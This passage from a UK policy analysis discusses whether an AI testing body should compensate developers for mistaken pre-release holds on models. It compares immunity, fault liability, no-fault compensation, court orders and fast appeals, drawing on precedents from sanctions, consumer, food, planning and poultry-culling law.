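Halliday and colleagues found only limited evidence of excessive caution, but they do not claim that other public services would respond as the roads departments did. They note that a claim over a pothole probably does less damage to a public body's reputation than one over policing or social work. A council also makes thousands of small decisions about its roads, so no single claim matters much, whereas a testing body would make only a handful of decisions, any of which could lead to a very large claim.

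### What financial supervisors think

Regulators of banks and insurers are a closer match, because they can restrict what a business does. Between May and July 2013, 119 senior financial supervisors across the EU answered an online survey about liability. The main results come from the 105 who believed their organisation could be held liable. They rated how far they agreed, for example, that the threat of liability led to less supervision than was desirable, or that their organisation would be more effective without that threat.

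Most of the supervisors rated the effect of liability as neutral or positive, and their answers suggested that it was at most a modest deterrent. Supervisors who knew of limits on their organisation's liability did not answer significantly differently from those who knew of none. If fear of claims were making regulators timid, the supervisors who knew of no limits should have reported a stronger deterrent effect.

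This finding has limits. The typical authority supplied only two answers, so the survey could have missed a real difference between protected and unprotected regulators. Few officials will admit, even to themselves, that they avoid necessary decisions for fear of being sued. The survey's statements also concerned liability in general, including claims by savers who think a regulator was too lenient. A supervisor worried about those claims would want to intervene more.

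Dutch supervisors gave similar answers in interviews published in 2006, when people could still sue them for ordinary negligence. They reported no defensive behaviour, and none asked for protection. The Netherlands still limited their liability to cases of gross negligence or bad faith in 2012.

Comparing what regulators did would be more informative than comparing what they thought. At the time of the survey, liability in the EU ranged from complete immunity in Germany and Austria to no-fault liability in Poland and Greece. A researcher could in principle compare how often regulators in these countries suspended a firm, and how often a court later found the suspension unjustified. The results would still be an imperfect guide to AI testing, because a regulator has usually supervised a bank for months before it stops the bank from taking deposits, while a testing body may have two weeks with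 a model that nobody has seen before.

### Sanctions and a £10,000 cap

Parliament has already restricted damages for precautionary decisions without waiting for better evidence. Under section 39 of the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018*, as first passed, a person who successfully challenged a sanctions decision could get damages only if the government had been negligent or had acted in bad faith.

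In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Parliament narrowed this further. Section 64 of the *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022* removed negligence as a ground for damages and let ministers cap awards. They set the cap at £10,000, though a court can exceed it if necessary to avoid breaching the claimant's human rights.

Claimants' lawyers criticised the change. Law360's *UK Damages Cap Threatens Rights of Sanctions Targets* (2022) calls its consequences for individuals "startling and significant" and points out that bad faith, which requires a deliberately wrong decision, is much harder to prove than negligence.

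The change shows that Parliament will restrict liability quickly when it wants the government to act fast, but not that the risk of damages had made sanctions officials timid. It would be an obvious precedent for ministers drafting an AI Act. A testing body with the same protection would pay nothing for an honest mistake, except in human rights claims. In the formula, that puts the body's share of the developer's loss close to zero, so any suspicion about a model would be enough to justify a hold.

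### Other reasons to hold or release

A testing body with complete immunity would still have other things to worry about, and some of them could easily matter more than damages.

The prospect of being blamed for a disaster pushes a testing body towards ordering holds. The FCA faced years of criticism over London Capital & Finance despite its legal immunity, while firms that it wrongly restricts get far less attention. If criminals used a newly cleared model to shut down a hospital, the testing body could expect at least as much anger as the FCA received.

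But a testing body will be blamed only if someone traces the harm to the model. Investigators may never find out which tool hackers used, or whether an older model would have worked just as well. A testing body might therefore be very cautious about spectacular dangers and too relaxed about harms that thousands of people suffer separately, such as slightly more convincing fraud.

By contrast, the need to stay on good terms with developers would make a testing body more reluctant to order a hold. If the AI Security Institute could order holds but still relied on companies to share their models voluntarily, each hold would put its access to the next model at risk. Suppose its officials disliked that prospect as much as a £5 million loss. Replacing lD with £5 million in the formula, with the body still feeling 1% of a £2 billion harm, gives a threshold of 20%, although nobody has paid compensation.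 An Act that compelled developers to hand over their models would remove much of this pressure.

Ministers are more likely than testers to worry that developers will skip the UK altogether, a worry close to the Business Secretary's objection to compulsory testing. The threat is not very convincing from a company with established British customers, because it would be giving up a year of British sales to avoid a four-week hold. Launching in America first and waiting a few weeks to see what the testing body does would be much cheaper.

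The cost of litigation also matters, whoever wins, because the developer could still seek judicial review and afford very good lawyers. A dispute about a four-week hold should cost far less than the £35 million the government spent on Bank Mellat's claim, but preparing evidence might keep a few researchers from testing models for months. Someone harmed by a model that the body cleared would find it much harder to bring a case, so the fear of litigation would mostly push the body towards clearing models.

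If a body like today's Institute gained the power to order holds, losing access to models and facing expensive court cases would probably deter it more than damages, which *Jain* and *Harris* already make unlikely. If Parliament introduced no-fault compensation, that could quickly become the biggest deterrent, depending on who had to pay.

### Whose money would it be?

If a testing body had to pay £20 million for a mistaken hold from its own budget, and that budget were the size of the AI Security Institute's, it would lose a quarter of its money for the year. It would then have to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly, so an error that harmed the developer would also create a safety risk for the public. The body's caution could also vary over the year. After paying twice by September, it might let through a model in October that it would have held in April.

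If the Treasury pays, the developer receives the same £20 million and the testing body can carry on as before. The testing body also bears very little of the loss, unless the Treasury takes the payment into account when it sets the next budget. The Scottish councils did something similar. They spread the cost of claims across the whole council, so the roads departments had no direct financial reason to avoid claims.

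An individual official should almost never have to pay. An official liable for half of one per cent of £20 million would owe £100,000, which would be ruinous for most civil servants, and nobody would give them a matching reward for a correct hold. Even an official who was confident in the test results would be tempted to let the release go ahead or pass the decision to someone more senior. Damages for misfeasance are easier to defend, because officials risk them only if they knowingly abuse their powers.

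The testing body would not have to pay all of the developer's compensation. The Treasury could pay the £20 million and charge the body £200,000 of it, which would bring the threshold in the earlier calculation back to 1%. Councils have a similar arrangement with their insurers, in which they pay the first part of each claim (the excess) themselves. The highest excess among the Scottish councils in the survey was £300,000.

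Choosing the right contribution for a testing body would take a lot of guesswork, because nobody can measure what share of a future disaster its officials would feel. The roads study gives some reason to doubt that a financial charge would have much effect. The Irish council that worked hardest to prevent claims had insurance with no excess, and its efforts were largely due to one enthusiastic risk officer. At another council, which had a high excess, a claims manager calculated that vehicle damage on one road had cost €17,500 in two months and asked for the road to be resurfaced. The local office and the central roads department both replied that they had no money.

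## What compensation rules could a UK AI statute adopt?

Parliament has already written compensation rules for products, food and building work that officials stop on suspicion. Some entitle the owner to compensation even when the official acted reasonably, which the general law of damages almost never does. An AI statute could copy one of these rules, give the testing body an immunity like the FCA's, or combine parts of both.

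### Existing rules for mistaken orders

The most generous rule is section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. An enforcement authority, usually a council, can serve a suspension notice if it has "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that goods break a safety rule. The notice can keep the goods off sale for up to six months. The authority must compensate anyone with an interest in the goods if "there has been no contravention in relation to the goods of any safety provision", unless the claimant's own neglect or default led to the notice. An arbitrator settles disputes about compensation.

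Suppose a council suspends sales of a toy drone because its battery caught fire in a test, and a laboratory later finds that the charger was faulty. Under section 14, the notice was lawful because the council had reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the council still has to pay compensation because the drone had broken no rule.

The section was still in force in August 2026, and later regulations apply versions of it to fireworks and electrical equipment. It covers goods, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that people use over the internet.

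Food law puts more pressure on officials to justify themselves quickly. Under section 12 of the Food Safety Act 1990, an officer who is satisfied that a food business poses an imminent risk to health can stop it at once by serving an emergency prohibition notice, without asking a court. The authority must compensate the owner for the loss unless it applies to a court within three days and the court declares that the risk existed "at the time when the notice was served". An authority that misses the deadline must pay even if the risk was real. Officers in England can also close a business under similar hygiene regulations from 2013, a step that the solicitor Suzanne Gallagher calls "serious and draconian".

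If an officer seizes suspect food, a magistrate decides whether to condemn it. If the magistrate refuses, the owner may get compensation. In a case published by The National Archives, meat suppliers traced this procedure to the 19th century.

Planning law allows compensation in fewer cases. A council that thinks building work breaks planning rules can serve an enforcement notice, which the owner can appeal against, and a stop notice, which halts the work in the meantime. Section 186 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, *Compensation for loss due to stop notice*, lets the owner claim if an appeal overturns the enforcement notice or the council withdraws it. But the council owes nothing if the owner wins only because the work should have permission, or if the council withdraws the notice because it has granted permission. Under a rule like this, a developer couldn't claim merely because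 the testing body later cleared its model.

Section 186 also excludes compensation for work that was itself a breach of planning control. In 2006 Bassetlaw council permitted a development on conditions that had to be met before work started. The developer started without meeting them, and the council served a stop notice. The enforcement notice on which it depended was overturned on appeal, but the Court of Appeal still refused compensation because the work had breached the conditions, according to Estates Gazette's *Huddlestone v Bassetlaw District Council*. An AI developer could be refused compensation for the same reason if the AI statute made it unlawful to release any large model before clearance.

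Such claims seem rare, at least in court. The *Huddlestone* dispute ran from 2009 to 2019, and Jonathan Mitchell writes in Local Government Lawyer that no court had considered section 186 before. Councils may have settled other claims privately, so the lack of court cases doesn't show how often they pay.

A successful claim can also yield very little. In *Graysmark v South Hams District Council*, reported by Estates Gazette and decided under an earlier planning Act, a developer claimed £426,000 over a stop notice the council had wrongly served. The Lands Tribunal awarded £1,976, and the developer appealed. The tribunal had treated the profit as delayed rather than lost, and allowed interest on the money already spent on the building plus a sum for the wait.

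That method would also reduce an AI claim. The assumptions behind the £4.4 million estimate for a four-week hold imply that the new model earns about £115 million in extra UK profit a year. Receiving all of that profit four weeks late would cost the developer about £440,000 at 5% interest, a tenth of the estimate. If a statute promised compensation for "loss" without defining it, the parties could argue over which figure was right.

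### When a minister gives the order

The consumer and food Acts each contain another power, which belongs to ministers and has no provision for compensation. Section 13 of the Consumer Protection Act lets the Secretary of State ban a company from supplying goods that the Secretary of State considers unsafe. Section 13 of the Food Safety Act lets ministers make emergency control orders, which can stop trade in a food across the country.

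Traders challenged the minister's power to stop food sales without compensation in *R v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte Eastside Cheese Company* (1999). In May 1998 a boy in Somerset fell ill with E. coli O157, a dangerous form of food poisoning, after eating Caerphilly cheese from a dairy called Duckett's. The minister made an emergency control order that stopped trade in all of Duckett's cheese. Eastside, which bought young cheese from the dairy and matured it into its own cheese, could no longer sell its stock. It argued that the government should have left the matter to councils, whose powers to seize food provided for compensation.

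The High Court agreed that the order was unlawful, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that the minister could choose the faster national power in good faith, even though this left the traders unpaid. It also held that judges should be slow to interfere when a minister has taken expert advice on a complicated public health question. The order controlled how the owners could use their property rather than taking it from them, so the lack of compensation did not make it disproportionate.

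If an AI Act provided compensation for the testing body's holds but not for a minister's, *Eastside Cheese* suggests that the government could often avoid paying by having the minister sign the order. The simplest solution would be to provide the same compensation whoever orders the hold.

Ministers already pay compensation in other fields. When the government kills healthy poultry to stop bird flu from spreading, the Animal Health Act 1981 requires it to compensate the owner. Several farmers argued that the government's method of calculating the payments made them too low, but they lost in *Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs v LJ Fairburn* (The National Archives). FTB Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Government's interpretation of poultry culling compensation legislation*, a summary from the chambers that acted for the government, explains that condemning birds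 to slaughter counted as a control on the use of property and did not breach A1P1. If a cull is only a control on use, a four-week hold certainly is too, so any payment for a lawful hold would be Parliament's choice.

One practical reason to compensate developers for mistaken holds is that they would then have less to fear from showing testers an unfinished model. Farmers who expect payment for healthy birds that are culled similarly have less to fear from reporting the first sick one.

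### What ministers and peers have proposed

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could have settled who pays, but the proposals put forward in August 2026 mostly left the question open. The government's clauses on banning risky suppliers, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), allow ministers to make an order only if they consider it necessary and proportionate. Ministers must also consult the supplier if that is practicable and would not harm national security. The clauses provide no compensation for the supplier or for the customer that has to remove its products.

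When the government introduced the Bill in November 2025, the responsible minister, Liz Kendall, stated that it was compatible with Convention rights. She gave no reasons in the statement, which is printed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), and the supplier clauses came nine months later. Ministers would have a good defence to most claims, because the supplier's loss would be mostly future income.

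Claims for cancelled contracts would be harder to dismiss, especially if the ban was secret. In Mott's case, the Environment Agency lost partly because it had never considered how its limits would affect his livelihood. Ministers who don't consult a supplier may know very little about what it stands to lose.

Such claims may be rare. Martin reports that the supplier clauses adapt powers that the government used against Huawei equipment in 5G networks, and NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security Resilience Bill means for organisations today* notes that those earlier powers have been used only once.

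Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a "last-resort" clause that would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. The High Court could make any order it thought fit, including "ordering compensation", but the clause has no test for when compensation is due.

As drafted, the right to go to the High Court also seems to belong to the wrong companies. It arises when the government closes premises or turns systems off because it believes a company has broken the emergency rules or is about to. A developer that obeys a shutdown order at once is not given the same right, although it may have lost just as much. (The clause refers to the wrong subsection at this point, so the result may be accidental.)

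Lord Clement-Jones also proposed a clause that would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems and suspend those that failed to meet them. The clause would require ministers to make rules about notice, representations, appeals and enforcement, but it does not mention compensation or immunity. Lord Holmes's private member's Bill to create an AI Authority does not mention them either.

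Proposals from peers outside the government often fail, and the Bill has progressed since August. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

### Five designs, two mistaken holds

An AI Act could deal with the cost of mistaken holds in at least five ways. We can compare them by assuming that a four-week hold costs the developer £4.4 million and considering two versions of the test. In the careless version, the testers leave a password in a file and nobody checks the logs. In the reasonable version, they check the logs and repeat the test, but the model is getting in through an obscure bug that exists only in the simulated network, and they take three weeks to find it.

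Both holds are also assumed to be lawful, so the developer has no claim under A1P1. The £3 million cap and the £2 million undertaking in the table are examples, not proposals from any source.

| Design | Payment after a careless test | Payment after a reasonable but wrong test | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Developer |
| Immunity with a complaints scheme | A modest sum, if anything | Nothing | Developer |
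| Liability for fault | £4.4 million, perhaps after a trial | Nothing | Testing body if careless, otherwise developer |
| No-fault compensation, capped at £3 million | £3 million | £3 million | Treasury |
| Court-ordered hold with a £2 million undertaking | £2 million | £2 million | Developer, with the testing body close behind |
| Court-ordered hold without an undertaking | Nothing | Nothing | Developer |

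Broad immunity costs the least to run and encourages quick decisions. However, it gives the testing body no financial reason to spend an hour checking the logs, and it makes one company pay for a precaution that protects everybody. Its defenders can reply that AI developers are rich, know the risk in advance and can keep selling their older models during a hold. That is a fair answer to OpenAI but a poor one to a British company with 12 employees and one product, whose bank may be no more patient than the Jains' bank was.

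A complaints scheme would at least give that company an independent finding that the testers had made a mistake. But a testing body with few written procedures could fare better under the scheme, because it would have fewer to break. If the scheme worked like the FCA's, developers would also object that the testing body could refuse to pay. Parliament could address this by making the Commissioner's recommendations binding up to, say, £250,000. That sum would matter little to a large developer but might keep a small one in business.

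Of these designs, only liability for fault would provide full compensation after the careless test and none after the reasonable one, so it gives the testing body the clearest reason to check its work. Parliament would have to create the duty of care, since the courts are unlikely to.

A developer that has lost £4.4 million will usually allege carelessness, whatever the testers did. Testers who had acted reasonably would win, but perhaps only after a year of litigation. The Act could shorten such disputes by protecting a body that had followed a published testing protocol, but this might encourage the same box-ticking as in the Scottish roads departments.

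Under capped no-fault compensation, the Treasury would pay £3 million in both versions without anyone having to argue about carelessness, and the developer would bear the other £1.4 million. The payment would reward developers for cooperating, as the poultry scheme does for farmers. It would do little to make testers careful unless the Treasury charged the testing body a small part of each payment.

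Many taxpayers would dislike paying £3 million to an American company because British officials had been sensibly cautious. The statute could instead raise the money from developers. If a testing body ordered five holds a year and four proved unnecessary, the scheme would cost at most £12 million, or £240,000 per release if there were 50 model releases a year. A charge based on UK revenue would be fairer to small companies than a flat fee per release, and the scheme would then amount to compulsory insurance.

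Requiring a court order for a hold would bring in a judge before the developer lost much, and that may matter more than the undertaking. In the careless version, a tester would have to sign a statement that the model broke in without help, and somebody might well check the logs first. In the reasonable version, the judge would see careful evidence and probably grant the order. Parliament could also reverse the *Sinaloa Gold* starting point for AI holds, so that the testing body normally had to give an undertaking.

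Judges may be too slow for a launch that is three days away, and most know little about testing AI models. A statute could avoid the delay by following the food rule. The testing body could order the hold itself on a Friday, for example, and apply to a court by Monday, paying the developer if it missed the deadline or failed to satisfy the judge. This would combine a quick order with early scrutiny and no-fault compensation, but somebody would still have to decide whether the danger was real.

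### Deciding whether a hold was unjustified

A café owner who receives a closure notice will probably clean the kitchen before the court hearing. Under food law, the court considers whether there was a risk when the officer served the notice, so a clean kitchen on the day of the hearing does not prove that the officer was wrong.

An AI scheme could use the same date and would have better evidence, because the testing body can keep an exact copy of the model it put on hold, whereas nobody can preserve a dirty kitchen. It would also need a copy of the filters, instructions and tools that the developer planned to launch with, because they can make an otherwise dangerous model safe. The developer could then improve its safeguards straight away without destroying the evidence for its claim.

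The Act should also say that improving a model is not an admission that it was dangerous. Otherwise, a developer's lawyers might advise it not to fix a real weakness until the claim was over. American courts have a similar rule for companies that repair a product after an accident.

Deciding in general whether a model was "dangerous" would be hard. Section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act* avoids much of this difficulty because its test is whether the goods broke a particular safety rule. A hold notice could likewise contain a claim that a later test could disprove, such as that the model can break into a well-protected company network without help in at least five out of 100 attempts. In both versions of the running example, an independent panel could remove the password or the bug and run the saved copy again. If the model got in only twice in 100 attempts, the hold would count as unjustified,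 even though the model was not harmless.

The testing body might respond by writing vague notices, so a developer should be able to ask a court to cancel a notice that doesn't make a testable claim. The Act would also need to say which testing methods count. Somebody may discover a year later how to break the model 40 times out of 100, and it would be unreasonable to leave every compensation claim open in case that happens. A retest within three months of the hold, using the best methods then available, seems a workable compromise.

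Some results will still be unclear, and compensation will then depend on who has the burden of proof. Under the food rule, the authority has to pay unless it satisfies the court that there was a risk. Under section 15 of the *Consumer Protection Act*, a court in England and Wales can cancel a suspension notice only if it is satisfied that the goods broke no safety rule, so the burden is on the owner. For an untested kind of danger, the consumer rule would leave most developers unpaid, while the food rule would often make the authority pay for holds on models that were in fact dangerous.

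A panel could also divide the loss by probability, as Mr Justice Norris did with Servier's two possible reactions in the perindopril case. If it thought there was a 30% chance that the model was as dangerous as the notice claimed, the developer would receive 70% of the capped £3 million payment, or £2.1 million. This rule would sometimes compensate the developer of a dangerous model. But an all-or-nothing rule would lead both sides to spend far more on expert witnesses, because a small change in the panel's opinion could move the payment from nothing to £3 million.

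A judge could chair the panel, sitting with university experts who played no part in the original test. Testers and developers should not be its only members, because testers would be judging their own work and developers would often be judging a rival's. Much of the hearing would have to be private, because evidence about how a model broke into a network could help someone else do the same.

### Shorter holds and faster appeals

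A £4.4 million loss spread evenly over four weeks is about £157,000 a day, so ending an unjustified hold early is better for everyone than arguing about compensation afterwards. However, this works much better for some mistakes than for others.

Suppose the Act required the testing body to show the developer its logs when it ordered the hold. In the careless version, the developer's engineers find the password that afternoon, and the body lifts the hold after two days. The loss falls from £4.4 million to about £310,000. In the reasonable version, the logs contain no sign of the error. A fast appeal would probably fail, because the testers' evidence looks strong until somebody finds the bug after three weeks. The hold then ends one week early, and the developer still loses £3.3 million. Fast appeals therefore help least after a reasonable mistake, when the developer would also get no compensation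 under fault-based liability.

The testing body may not want to share its logs, because a developer could use them to train its next model to pass the same test. The body could let a few of the developer's engineers read the logs in a secure room, and it could then change the test.

If a statute limits how long a hold can last, it also needs to restrict repeat holds. The *Consumer Protection Act* forbids a second suspension notice for the same person and goods unless a prosecution or an application to forfeit the goods is already under way. An AI Act could let a hold lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it, and allow a second hold only if the body had new evidence. But a body that needs ten days to understand a strange result might then have to let a dangerous model be released on the seventh because it couldn't yet persuade a judge.

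Parliament hasn't treated short time limits as a complete substitute for compensation. A temporary stop notice in planning law lasts no more than 56 days in England, and the owner can still claim compensation in some circumstances.

Testing models earlier would also reduce the losses from holds. If developers had to hand over a finished model six weeks before launch, the testing body could find and correct most of its own mistakes before anyone lost a sale. But this rule could itself delay releases. If it delayed each of 50 releases a year by two weeks, it would cause 100 weeks of delay, as much as 25 four-week holds. It would be better to let developers submit a nearly finished version while they were still preparing the launch, and have the testing body run a short second test on whatever they changed.
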